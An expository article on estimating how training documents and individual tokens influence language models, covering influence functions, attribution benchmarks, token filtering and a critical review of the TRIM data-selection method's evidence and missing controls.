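A token map of a prompt colours each word by its estimated effect on a fixed model's output. Token maps also appear on training documents, where the colours show each word's estimated effect on the model, and through it on the output for a fixed prompt.

Neither map can replace the other. A prompt map depends only on the prompt and the finished parameters, so two models with identical parameters have identical prompt maps even if they learned from different documents. For example, a model that stores only the average of its training data ends up with 2 whether it learned from 1, 2 and 3 or from 0, 2 and 4. Conversely, suppose a model learned from a training document to continue "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen". The word "hydrogen" was important in the document but isn't in the prompt, and its importance in training doesn't show whether the model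 would still answer "hydrogen" if "composed" were deleted from the prompt.

A map of a training document is also harder to test, because one has to change the document and retrain the model. This is so expensive for large models that researchers mostly rely on estimates.

### The influence of a document

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce its average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ training examples. For a language model, the loss on a token is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimate how the trained parameters would change if a document $d$ counted for slightly more. If $d$ gets an extra weight $\varepsilon$, the slope of the total loss is zero at the new minimum:

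$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(d, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\, \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(d) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$. The query $q$ is the prompt together with the answer to be explained. By the chain rule, its loss changes at the rate $-\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(d)$. Reversing the sign gives an influence score that is positive if the document makes the answer more likely:

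$$\text{influence}(d, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

The document gradient gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian shrinks that push in directions where the rest of the training data holds the parameters firmly. The query gradient converts the remaining movement into an effect on the answer.

For the model that stores an average, suppose the loss on a number $z$ is $(\theta - z)^2/2$. Training on 1, 2 and 3 gives $\theta = 2$ and $H = 1$. If 6 is added to the training data, its gradient is $2 - 6 = -4$. With $\varepsilon = 1/3$, the formula predicts that $\theta$ will rise by 4/3, but the new average is 3, a rise of only 1. The formula overestimates the rise because it extends the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ in a straight line. With 3,000 numbers instead of three, the error is almost zero.

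The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but language models usually stop training earlier, and many different parameter settings fit their data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation of the Hessian that always has an inverse. Their scores estimate what would happen if the finished model were nudged towards the document while staying close to its present state. They checked the scores against the results of this nudging, not against full retraining, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training. To handle models with up to 52 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian separately for each layer.

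### The share of each token

A network applies the same weights at every position in a document, so the document's gradient is a sum of parts $g_t$, one for each position $t$. The influence score splits in the same way:

$$\text{influence}(d, q) = \sum_t \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} g_t$$

Software can colour each token by its term in this sum. The terms add up to the right total, but a token's term doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token. Each $g_t$ depends on the model's internal state at position $t$, which contains information from earlier tokens, and on how that state affects the predictions of later tokens. Grosse and colleagues give the example of attention heads that gather information at punctuation marks. A full stop could then get a high score even though deleting an earlier word would have changed the training more.

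The colours also fall one token before the word being predicted. If a document is influential because the model learns to predict "George" in "President George Washington", the map highlights "President", the position from which the model makes that prediction. The sign of a token's term, positive or negative, is also hard to interpret, and Grosse and colleagues learned little from it.

They also tried two scores that come closer to measuring the effect of deleting a token. The prediction score estimates the effect of no longer training the model to predict the token, and the input score estimates the effect of weakening the token's embedding in the input. For the prompt "Water is composed of", the most influential document they found contained the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". The simple map highlighted "of", probably because the model predicts "hydrogen" from there.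 The input map gave its highest score to "water" and the prediction map to "hydrogen". A single colour can't show both of a token's roles in training, as context for later words and as a word to predict.

The two additional maps look more sensible, but Grosse and colleagues did not retrain a model to check them. They recommend using the simple map to find the influential sentence or paragraph, not the exact word. Even a document with all the relevant words may have little influence. In their experiments, documents had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero.

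### A benchmark with known sources

It's usually impossible to tell which documents taught a model a fact, because the training data may repeat the fact in many places. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, a planted-cue test for training data. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about invented things, so only those documents could have taught the model the answers.

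In the first task, the documents describe functions that always return the same value. One function might return v2 for every number, and both its name and v2 are new tokens. In the second task, the documents state rules for sorting objects into a "Cedar" or a "Birch" queue. A suitcase with a red strap might go to Birch, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. The test questions in both tasks are worded differently from the documents. In the second task, they also use a new noun, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties.

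Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In one version of the function task, they also added an equal number of distractors. A distractor is a single line that copies the form of the test question and gives the same answer, but for another function. If a fact has $N$ true documents, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$. Most experiments used 50 facts, so a random ranking would have a recall of about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

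Gradient methods did badly. The recall of TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, fell from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK's recall was almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found every true document in both tasks without distractors and an average of 96% with them. The documents share distinctive words with the questions, such as the function's name. But BM25 never runs the model, so it would produce the same ranking for a model that had never trained on these documents. High recall therefore shows that a method can find documents that state a fact, but not that it measures their influence.

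### Why well-learned words disappear

Yu and colleagues looked at the token scores to find out why the gradient methods failed. For one question about a sorting rule, the highest-scoring words in a true document were the names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. When they changed the loss used to calculate the gradients, the highest-scoring words were the ones that give the answer, and the document ranked 12th.

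The usual loss is cross-entropy (CE), $-\log p$. The replacement is the negative log-odds (NLO), $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are

$$\frac{d\,\text{CE}}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p} \qquad\qquad \frac{d\,\text{NLO}}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The first is $1-p$ times the second, and by the chain rule the same holds for the gradients with respect to the model's parameters:

$$\nabla\, \text{CE} = (1-p)\, \nabla\, \text{NLO}$$

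If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, its cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. This difference can reverse a ranking, as this invented example shows.

| Predicted token | Probability | Score with log-odds | Factor 1 − p | Score with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "suitcase" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Birch" | 0.99 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A probability of 0.99 is realistic here. In the function task with distractors, $1-p$ averaged about 0.007 to 0.009 over the tokens of true documents and 0.17 to 0.20 over those of distractors. TRAK multiplies each document's score by this average, so this factor alone favors distractors by roughly 20 to 30 times.

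The cross-entropy gradient is correctly tiny for a word that the model already predicts almost perfectly, because one more pass over that word would hardly change the model. But people who trace an answer to its source generally want to know how the model learned it, and the word probably had a much larger gradient before the model learned to predict it. The log-odds gradient restores that word's weight. It also departs from the derivation of the influence score, which requires the loss that training minimised, and Yu and colleagues still use the Hessian estimate for cross-entropy in methods such as EK-FAC. The change therefore needs support from experiments.

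### Keeping only the top tokens

Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each document by the average of its ten highest token scores instead of all of them. The table shows the recall of Grad-Dot, which multiplies the two gradients without the Hessian, for one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per function.

| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
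| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across both tasks and all dataset sizes, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods to which both applied. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that only a few tokens contain the evidence, and averaging over the whole document obscures their signal with noise.

Document length explains part of this gain. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a true document about 240, so averaging over all tokens favours the distractor. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores over all tokens instead of averaging them, mean recall with distractors rose from 0.05 to 0.85 for Grad-Dot and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Using only the top ten tokens gave 0.99 and 1.00. Without distractors, the documents have similar lengths, and in the corresponding example changing the loss alone raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.11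 to 1.00. On the sorting rules, the new loss raised it from 0.07 to 0.39, and keeping only the top ten tokens then raised it to 0.47.

The benchmark shows which documents taught the model, but not which words in them did so. Answer words plausibly matter most, and the better ranking of true documents is indirect evidence for the new token maps. A direct test would be to delete the highlighted words from the documents and retrain the model.

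### Removing documents and training again

Yu and colleagues did retrain a model after removing whole documents, using the existing FTRACE-TREX collection. It contains about 1.56 million training examples drawn from encyclopedia-style sentences, with labels showing which examples state which fact. They took 50 facts that a small model, mT5-small, had learned from these examples. They used each method to choose 11,522 examples to remove, less than 1% of the total. They then trained the model eight times without those examples and compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with the 86% average for models trained on the full collection.

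| Method | Drop with original score | Drop with log-odds, all tokens | Drop with log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points | no token scores |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points | 46 points |
| Grad-Dot | 7 points | 22 points | 23 points |

A larger drop means the model's answers depended more on the examples the method chose. The correction to the loss clearly worked here too, but the benefit of isolating a few tokens mostly did not carry over. The researchers tried removing three different numbers of examples, and keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points. In one case it made Grad-Dot's result worse, reducing the drop from 22 to 16 points. Perhaps there was little to gain because these examples are short and so contain less irrelevant text than the invented documents.

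The experiment also casts doubt on recall as a measure of influence. Removing every example labelled as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25's selection included 76% of those examples, and removing it lowered accuracy by 15 points. The best EK-FAC selection included only 28% of them, but removing it lowered accuracy by 46 points.

One reason is that a model can learn to answer a question from documents that don't state the answer. Yu and colleagues report that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the pattern of answers for a type of question. If the question is where somebody was born, examples about other people's birthplaces could teach the model to answer with a city. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same types as the 50, and hardly at all on facts of other types. The selected examples did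 affect the model, but it would be misleading to call them the sources of the 50 facts.

### Errors in following a training run

If the trouble is that a finished model has already learned the important words, one remedy is to calculate scores during training. Trajectory-based attribution does this by following the parameters from step to step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examine how accurate such scores are. Their target is the change in the final loss on a query if the model had skipped one example in one training step. For step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, the standard estimate is

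$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(d, \theta_s)$$

The learning rate $\eta_s$ sets the size of the step, and the gradient on the right is the example's contribution to the update at that step. The product in brackets accounts for the effect of later steps, which can shrink the original change. For example, with a single parameter and $\eta_t H_t = 0.1$, 20 later steps leave $0.9^{20}$, about 12%, of that change. The query gradient then converts the remaining change into an effect on the loss.

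Deng and colleagues sort the errors into three kinds. The formula may not match how the model was trained, it contains mathematical approximations, and the hardware adds small random differences that no formula can remove.

The largest error of the first kind comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The standard formula assumes stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters in proportion to the current gradient. But developers train most language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Skipping an example therefore also changes the running averages used in later steps.

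Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared the effects estimated by both formulas with those measured by retraining. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

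The right formula helps a lot, but a correlation of 0.28 is still poor. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step's effect as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, because each step is larger, and with the number of steps still to come, because the errors add up.

Data selection methods can choose training examples by their estimated effect on the model at the end of training or only a few steps ahead. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, estimating the effect a short or moderate number of steps ahead often worked as well as estimating it at the end, or better. The best number of steps was larger at lower learning rates.

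These experiments scored whole examples, but they also matter for token maps, because dividing a document's wrong score among its tokens leaves the total wrong. A method that follows the training run can also miss words the model has since learned. In the invented-function task without distractors, TracIn, which adds up scores from eight saved stages of training, had an average recall of 0.21 with the usual loss, a small improvement on Grad-Dot's 0.07. The models may have learned most of the answers before the first saved stage.

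### Scores that decide what a model trains on

Some methods score tokens to choose which ones to train on, not to explain a trained model. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that a model learns little from most tokens. As they continued to train a small model on mathematical web pages, the loss fell markedly for only 26% of tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%.

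They first trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. They then scored each token of the web pages by its excess loss:

$$\text{excess loss} = L_{\text{current}} - L_{\text{reference}}$$

If a token has a loss of 3.0 in the current model and 1.0 in the reference model, its excess loss is 2.0, which suggests the current model could learn to predict it. A random serial number might have losses of 6.0 and 5.8, so its excess loss would be only 0.2. The current model still uses every token as context, but it learns to predict only the 60% or 70% with the highest excess loss.

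Selecting tokens this way raised average accuracy on mathematical tests by 16.5 percentage points for a model with about 1 billion parameters and by 10.4 points for one with 7 billion, compared with ordinary continued training on the same web pages. The gain is evidence that the selection helped as a whole, but it doesn't show that each selected token was useful. Some of the gain may come from the curated text that influenced the choice of tokens, since the comparison models never used this text.

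Excess loss and influence can give the same word opposite colours because they serve different purposes. If a model already predicts "Birch" with a probability of 0.99, its loss on that word is only 0.01, so it has little left to learn and Lin and colleagues' method would probably skip the word. But someone tracing how the model learned the sorting rule would want it highlighted.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, select tokens for the opposite purpose, to stop a model from learning something. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a classifier to mark medical tokens. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, filtering the marked tokens in two ways. The first method let the model read these tokens but did not train it to predict them. The second also replaced them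 in the text with a blank. The same distinction, between a token as context and a token as a word to predict, made the "water" maps differ. Under the first method, the model may still learn something about medical words from their surroundings.

For the largest model, replacing the tokens worsened the prediction of medical text as much as cutting the computation for ordinary training by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not do noticeably worse on other subjects. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

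Because Rathi and Radford trained new models, this is direct evidence that the marked tokens, taken together, were necessary for most of the medical ability. But the classifier marks tokens by their subject, not by their measured effect on a model, so a map of its scores shows which words are medical, and many of those words may have contributed nothing. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can be highly effective if it marks tokens more liberally and the model trains for long enough, so the filter can succeed even when many individual labels are wrong.

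## Judging data selection by its highlighted words

A method for choosing training examples may highlight words that suit a task perfectly, but improve the model for a different reason. Developers can easily miss this because they can read a list of words in minutes, but have to train more models to find the cause of an improvement.

*TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing data for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. Given a few examples of a target task, TRIM picks the most similar examples from a large pool. According to the paper's summary for general readers, in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, it selects examples whose "important tokens best match what the model needs to learn". A January 2026 revision of the paper lists some of the words involved,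 such as "solution" for exam questions, and "half" and "Since" for maths problems.

These words look right, so an evaluator may well conclude that they are why the method works. That conclusion depends on four claims, each of which can be false even if the ones before it are true.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The highlighted words fit the task. | Mix the maps with maps of shuffled scores, and ask readers who don't know which is which. |
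| The score measures how well an example fits this task. | Choose examples for one task and test the trained model on another. |
| The chosen examples teach the task. | Train one model on them and another on equally many random examples. |
| The gain comes from the highlighted words. | Change the token scores, or remove the highlighted words from the chosen examples, and train again. |

Looking only at the words tests at most the first claim, and not very well, since most readers can find a reason why "half" belongs in a maths problem.

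### How TRIM scores an example

TRIM works in five steps:

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool. This warmed-up model calculates all the scores.
2. Run it on the target examples and give each token an attention-based importance score $\alpha$, called its saliency.
3. For each token type, meaning each distinct entry in the vocabulary, combine all its occurrences in the target examples into one list of numbers, called a fingerprint.
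4. Compare every token in a candidate example with the fingerprint of its type.
5. Combine the results into one score per candidate, and keep the candidates with the highest scores.

A token's saliency is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how sharply the token focuses its own attention, from 0 if the attention is spread evenly to 1 if it all goes to a single position. The second measures how much attention the token receives compared with the rest of the text.

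The fingerprint of type $t$ is a weighted average of the model's last-layer states at the places where the type occurs:

$$f_t = \frac{\sum_{o} \alpha_o\, \hat{h}_o}{\bigl\lVert \sum_{o} \alpha_o\, \hat{h}_o \bigr\rVert}$$

Here $o$ runs over the occurrences, and $\hat{h}_o$ is the state at occurrence $o$, scaled to length 1. Dividing by the length of the sum gives the fingerprint length 1 too.

A candidate's token at position $j$ gets a score $s_j$, the cosine of the angle between its state and the fingerprint of its type. If the type does not occur in the target examples, TRIM falls back on the fingerprinted type with the most similar embedding and multiplies the cosine by a penalty factor. The candidate's score is then

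$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}(s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max(s_j)$$

plus, in the implementation, a small bonus for the share of its tokens that received a score.

Suppose a candidate contains "half of the", with cosines of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The mean is 0.75 and the maximum is 0.90, so the score without the bonus is 0.825. A map of these cosines would shade "the" darkest, and "the" also supplies the maximum. The formula doesn't account for "half" being the more mathematical word, because it doesn't use the saliency scores directly once the fingerprints exist.

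### Where the saliency cancels out

Raw attention is a poor guide to what a model depends on, but this matters for TRIM only if the saliency scores affect which examples it selects. The published formula gives them surprisingly little influence on that selection.

If a type occurs only once in the target examples, its sum has a single term, and

$$f_t = \frac{\alpha\,\hat{h}}{\lVert \alpha\,\hat{h} \rVert} = \hat{h}$$

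for any positive $\alpha$. If "half" occurs once in ten maths problems, it has exactly the same fingerprint whether its saliency is 0.9 or 0.1.

Nagaraj and colleagues also tried an inverse document frequency (IDF) factor, which is meant to give rare words more weight. If this factor multiplies the saliency in the formula, it has the same value $g_t$ at every occurrence of a type. It can therefore be taken out of both sums, and it always cancels:

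$$\frac{\sum_o g_t\,\alpha_o\,\hat{h}_o}{\bigl\lVert \sum_o g_t\,\alpha_o\,\hat{h}_o \bigr\rVert} = f_t$$

In their experiment on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy was 49.43% without the IDF factor and 49.31% with it. One would expect a difference this small from random variation between training runs. Both cancellations follow from the published formula, but the researchers' code may differ from it, for instance by applying the factor when it scores candidates.

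Saliency can affect a fingerprint only if the type occurs more than once, with different states. Suppose the states at two occurrences are 60 degrees apart, and one has three times the saliency of the other. The fingerprint then points about 16 degrees away from the equally weighted one, a cosine of 0.96. In a handful of short problems, the types that repeat are mostly common words, punctuation and digits. Saliency therefore probably has the most influence on the fingerprints of these types, which nobody would cite as evidence that the method captures what the task is about.

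Saliency doesn't give one type more weight than another either. Even if "half" had high saliency everywhere and "the" had low saliency, both fingerprints would have a length of 1.

The list of fingerprinted words doesn't show that attention singled out "half", let alone that "half" improved the trained model. Every type in the scored part of the target examples gets a fingerprint, including "the" if it occurs there. "Half" is on the list because it occurs in a maths problem and the researchers picked it as an example. They would have had the same words to pick from if the model's weights had been random.

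### The evidence that the selection works

The evidence for the selector itself is much better. In the most striking experiment, Nagaraj and colleagues gave each method ten target examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had it choose 5% of a general pool of 270,679 examples. They then trained Llama-2-7B, an older 7-billion-parameter model, on each selection. One rival method, LESS, picks the examples whose gradients are most similar to those of the target examples.

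| Training data | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| none | 14.00% |
| random 5% | 18.21% |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 20.72% |
| 5% chosen by TRIM | 29.52% |
| the whole pool | 30.25% |

The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.6 points, so variation between runs can't explain a lead of almost 9 points over LESS. The chosen examples clearly helped the model with these problems.

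Other results are less impressive. TRIM and LESS essentially tied on MMLU, at 49.33% and 49.23%. When selecting half of about 262,000 maths examples, TRIM, LESS and a third method all averaged about 48% on three benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for random choice. With 13 target examples instead of 260, TRIM's average fell to 38.6%, below random choice.

Some evidence also suggests that the scores are specific to the task. Examples that TRIM chose for GSM8K raised the model's accuracy on MMLU only from 45.6% to 46.1%, while examples chosen for MMLU raised it about 3 points more. If the scores measured only the general quality of an example, the target shouldn't have mattered this much.

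These experiments support the second and third claims in the evaluator's reasoning, at least for some tasks. They don't test the fourth, because any other way of finding the same examples would have produced the same gain.

### What happens when parts are changed

In one test, Nagaraj and colleagues swapped answers among the target problems. With all ten problems mismatched, accuracy on GSM8K was still 27.29%, which is 9.1 points above random selection. The correct answers gave a gain of 11.3 points, so about 80% of the gain remained.

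TRIM therefore doesn't need target examples that pair each answer with its own question. It seems to be enough that the examples contain the right kind of text. However, an answer that follows the wrong question is still coherent step-by-step arithmetic, so the test leaves most of the words and much of their context unchanged. Much of the attention within each answer also stays the same, so the test can't show whether saliency matters.

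The experiments on MMLU are more informative about the parts of the method.

| Change to TRIM | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| standard settings | 49.43% |
| saliency from the last 3 layers only | 48.78% |
| mean instead of mean and maximum | 48.26% |
| no fallback for unseen types | 44.79% |
| no warm-up before scoring | 44.26% |

(For the standard settings, the revised version gives 49.33% in the comparison of layers and 49.43% in the others.)

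The fallback matters far more than most of the other settings. It applies only to words that do not occur in the target examples, and it finds substitutes for them by comparing embeddings, without using attention. Without the fallback, only words with their own fingerprints can add to a candidate's score. After training on the resulting selection, the model scored slightly below the 45.6% it achieved on MMLU without additional training, so the fingerprinted words alone did not help TRIM find useful examples for that test. In an earlier experiment on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, removing the fallback lowered accuracy from 40.76% to 36.27%.

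The obvious test of the saliency scores is to make them all equal, or shuffle them among the tokens, and change nothing else. No ablation table in the first version or the January 2026 revision includes such a test. The first version varies the fallback, the pooling of token scores, the warm-up and the number of layers that supply the saliency, and the revision adds IDF.

The best evidence for the saliency scores comes from changing the number of layers used to compute them. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 38.35% with the last three layers and 40.76% with the last six, which suggests that the scores can affect the result. On MMLU, the same change made a difference of only about half a point. Both tests compare one set of attention scores with another, though, and equal weights might do as well as either.

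Another experiment counts against the idea that the important tokens show what the model needs to learn. Nagaraj and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B to select examples for Mistral-7B, a larger model of a different design. Mistral's average accuracy on three tests was 65.39% with these examples, compared with 64.83% with examples selected using Mistral itself and 63.20% with random ones. On the maths collection, selection worked about as well with a model of only 70 million parameters as with one of 7 billion. Using a small model saves computing time, but it means that a token map can come from a model other than the one being trained, and that this other model's needs hardly seem to matter.

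### Other explanations for the gain

If the highlighted words don't explain the large improvement on GSM8K, the source of the examples might. The pool combines four collections, one of which contains 100,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, or 37% of the total. In the first version, 67% of the examples that TRIM chose for GSM8K came from this collection. A developer could reach the same share without scoring any tokens, by drawing more examples from it at random. Nagaraj and colleagues point out that, across methods and tasks, taking more from a particular collection did not consistently improve results. The choice of collection may therefore be only part of the explanation, but they did not measure how large a part.

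Length is another possible explanation. The examples TRIM chose for GSM8K averaged 446 tokens, compared with 323 for LESS. Both methods chose the same number of examples, so the model trained on TRIM's selection received about 38% more text. Nagaraj and colleagues present this as an advantage, because gradient methods tend to favour short examples. But TRIM's formula may have the opposite bias. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of matching its fingerprint almost perfectly, independently of the others. A 50-token example then has a 39% chance of containing such a match, and a 400-token example has a 98% chance, so the maximum tends to be higher for longer texts. Longer worked answers might well teach arithmetic better, but in that case one could simply choose long examples.

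The examples may also just share words with the target problems. On three tests of everyday reasoning, TRIM averaged 45.37%, LESS 44.21%, the keyword search BM25 44.02% and random choice 42.03%. BM25 achieved about 60% of TRIM's gain over random choice without using a language model to score the examples. But the GSM8K comparison, where TRIM's lead is largest, doesn't include BM25.

### How simple methods compare

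*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace or choose training data, provides a useful comparison because it does not introduce a selection method of its own. It tested several methods with the same data pool and training procedure. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, a more capable model than the one in the TRIM experiment. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. RDS+ compares the model's internal states for each candidate example with those for the target examples.

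| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| three random draws, lowest to highest | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS never did better than the best random draw, although it required eleven times as much computation as random selection. RDS+ was the best method on MMLU and BBH, but no better than random on GSM8K. A single random draw would have been a poor baseline, since two draws could differ by 1.5 points on MMLU. That gap is larger than TRIM's average lead over LESS on the everyday reasoning tests, though those tests used a different model and pool.

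Jiao and colleagues did not test TRIM, so their results can't show how it would have done. The success of RDS+ suggests a plausible explanation, that comparing internal states is useful with or without attention scores. TRIM makes this comparison token by token. In the TRIM experiments, a simpler method that compares only the state at the last token did worse than BM25, so the finer comparison may be a real advantage. That advantage would not show that TRIM identifies important words.

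The details of an evaluation can decide which method wins. When Jiao and colleagues chose web pages for the earlier stage of training, they made the selection more varied by adding random noise to the scores, with the amount controlled by a setting called the temperature. The same method beat random choice at some temperatures and did worse than it at others. The best temperature also differed between an early and a later stage of training. Their main table reports results for the best temperatures, which favors the scoring methods because random choice has no temperature to adjust.

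Jiao and colleagues also show that a method can respond to the right words and still pick the wrong examples. The task was to find a small number of toxic examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. On a measure where 1 is perfect, a method that compares internal states scored 0.99 with Llama 3.1 8B. When they added harmless examples in which a chatbot refuses a toxic request, its score fell to 0.59. The score for LESS fell from 0.63 to 0.37. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.83 before the addition and 0.82 after.

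A refusal resembles a harmful answer because both respond to the same kind of request and may repeat some of its words. A token map could highlight the same alarming words in both, and a reader would agree that they fit the topic. But one teaches the model to refuse and the other to comply, so an example can match a task's vocabulary and still teach the opposite of what the developer wants.

### Sensible examples with unreliable effects

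In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether examples with high influence scores teach the target behaviour. They wanted models to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used 300 such questions to calculate influence scores for the examples in an instruction-tuning dataset.

The examples at both ends of the ranking look sensible. In one scored as helpful, somebody asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer explains that a fictional character's number can't be provided. In one scored as harmful, somebody asks whether two pieces of music are similar, "or not something you know", and the answer compares them anyway. Most evaluators would probably accept these examples as proof that the scores work.

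Luo and colleagues then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each time changing the weight of 2.5% of the examples. They kept the order of the training data fixed so that reshuffling could not cause a difference. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples or deleting the harmful ones should have made the models decline more often, but the effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which examples with high influence scores also had little advantage over random ones when researchers removed them or gave them more weight.

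However, the scores had apparently identified instructions where a different answer makes a large difference, even though the existing answers had little reliable effect. When Luo and colleagues kept the instructions of the selected examples but replaced the answers with refusals, the models refused more often. Replacing the answers with ones that encourage answering had the opposite effect. Both effects were substantially larger than when the researchers rewrote randomly chosen examples.

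This distinction matters for data selection because a selected example normally keeps its original answer. But the experiment doesn't apply directly to TRIM. Changing the weight of 2.5% of a dataset leaves the rest in place, while TRIM replaces the entire training set with its selection. That could easily have a larger effect, and the TRIM results on GSM8K show that it sometimes does.

### Controls that separate the explanations

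Each rival explanation for a gain calls for its own comparison.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| several random draws with the same number of examples | any training on this pool would help |
| random draws with the same lengths and the same mix of collections | the gain comes from longer texts or a better source |
| BM25 with the same target examples | shared words are enough |
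| the same method with equal or shuffled token scores | the token scores contribute nothing |
| several runs, each with new target examples | the result depends on luck |
| maps shown to readers who don't know the method | readers would accept almost any highlighted content words |

*Train on Validation*, another selection method that pools token scores, comes with several of these controls. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, start from a symmetry. If a model takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on example $x$, its loss on example $z$ falls by approximately

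$$\eta\, \nabla L(z)^\top\, \nabla L(x)$$

Swapping $x$ and $z$ does not change this product. So one can train on the target examples once and measure how the model's predictions for each pool example change, instead of training on each pool example and measuring the effect on the target task. In the simplest version, a token's score is the change in its log-probability, and an example's score is the average over the tokens of its answer.

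Jain and colleagues noticed that their scores favoured short examples. This happens because, if the changes for individual tokens vary independently, the average over 10 tokens varies five times as much as the average over 250, so short examples fill both ends of the ranking. To correct this, they divided the pool into ten groups by length and took the same number of top-scoring examples from each.

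They also tuned the learning rate for random selection, which put their own method at a disadvantage, and trained on the same number of batches whatever the size of the selection. For instruction tuning, they repeated every experiment ten times, drawing new pools, target examples and test examples each time. Three training runs on one selection would be much less informative, because ten target examples may be unusually good or bad by chance. These controls make it more credible that the selection helps, but they do not show which tokens were responsible, even though the method scores tokens.

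Comparing TRIM with a version that scores all tokens equally would take little work. The developer sets every $\alpha$ to 1, recalculates the fingerprints from the ten target examples, and ranks the pool again. If the selection barely changes, saliency can't be the reason for the gain, and no training is needed. If the selections differ, the developer trains a model on each and compares them over several runs. Shuffling the saliency scores within each target example is also useful because it keeps their distribution the same.

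Testing the words themselves requires a separate experiment. Researchers could blank out the highest-scoring tokens in the chosen examples, train a new model, and compare it with a model trained after blanking out the same number of other tokens. If accuracy falls equally in both models, the highlighted words were no more useful than the rest. A milder version leaves the words in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The comparison should match both the number and the kinds of words removed, since losing nouns probably does more damage than losing articles, whatever the selection method.

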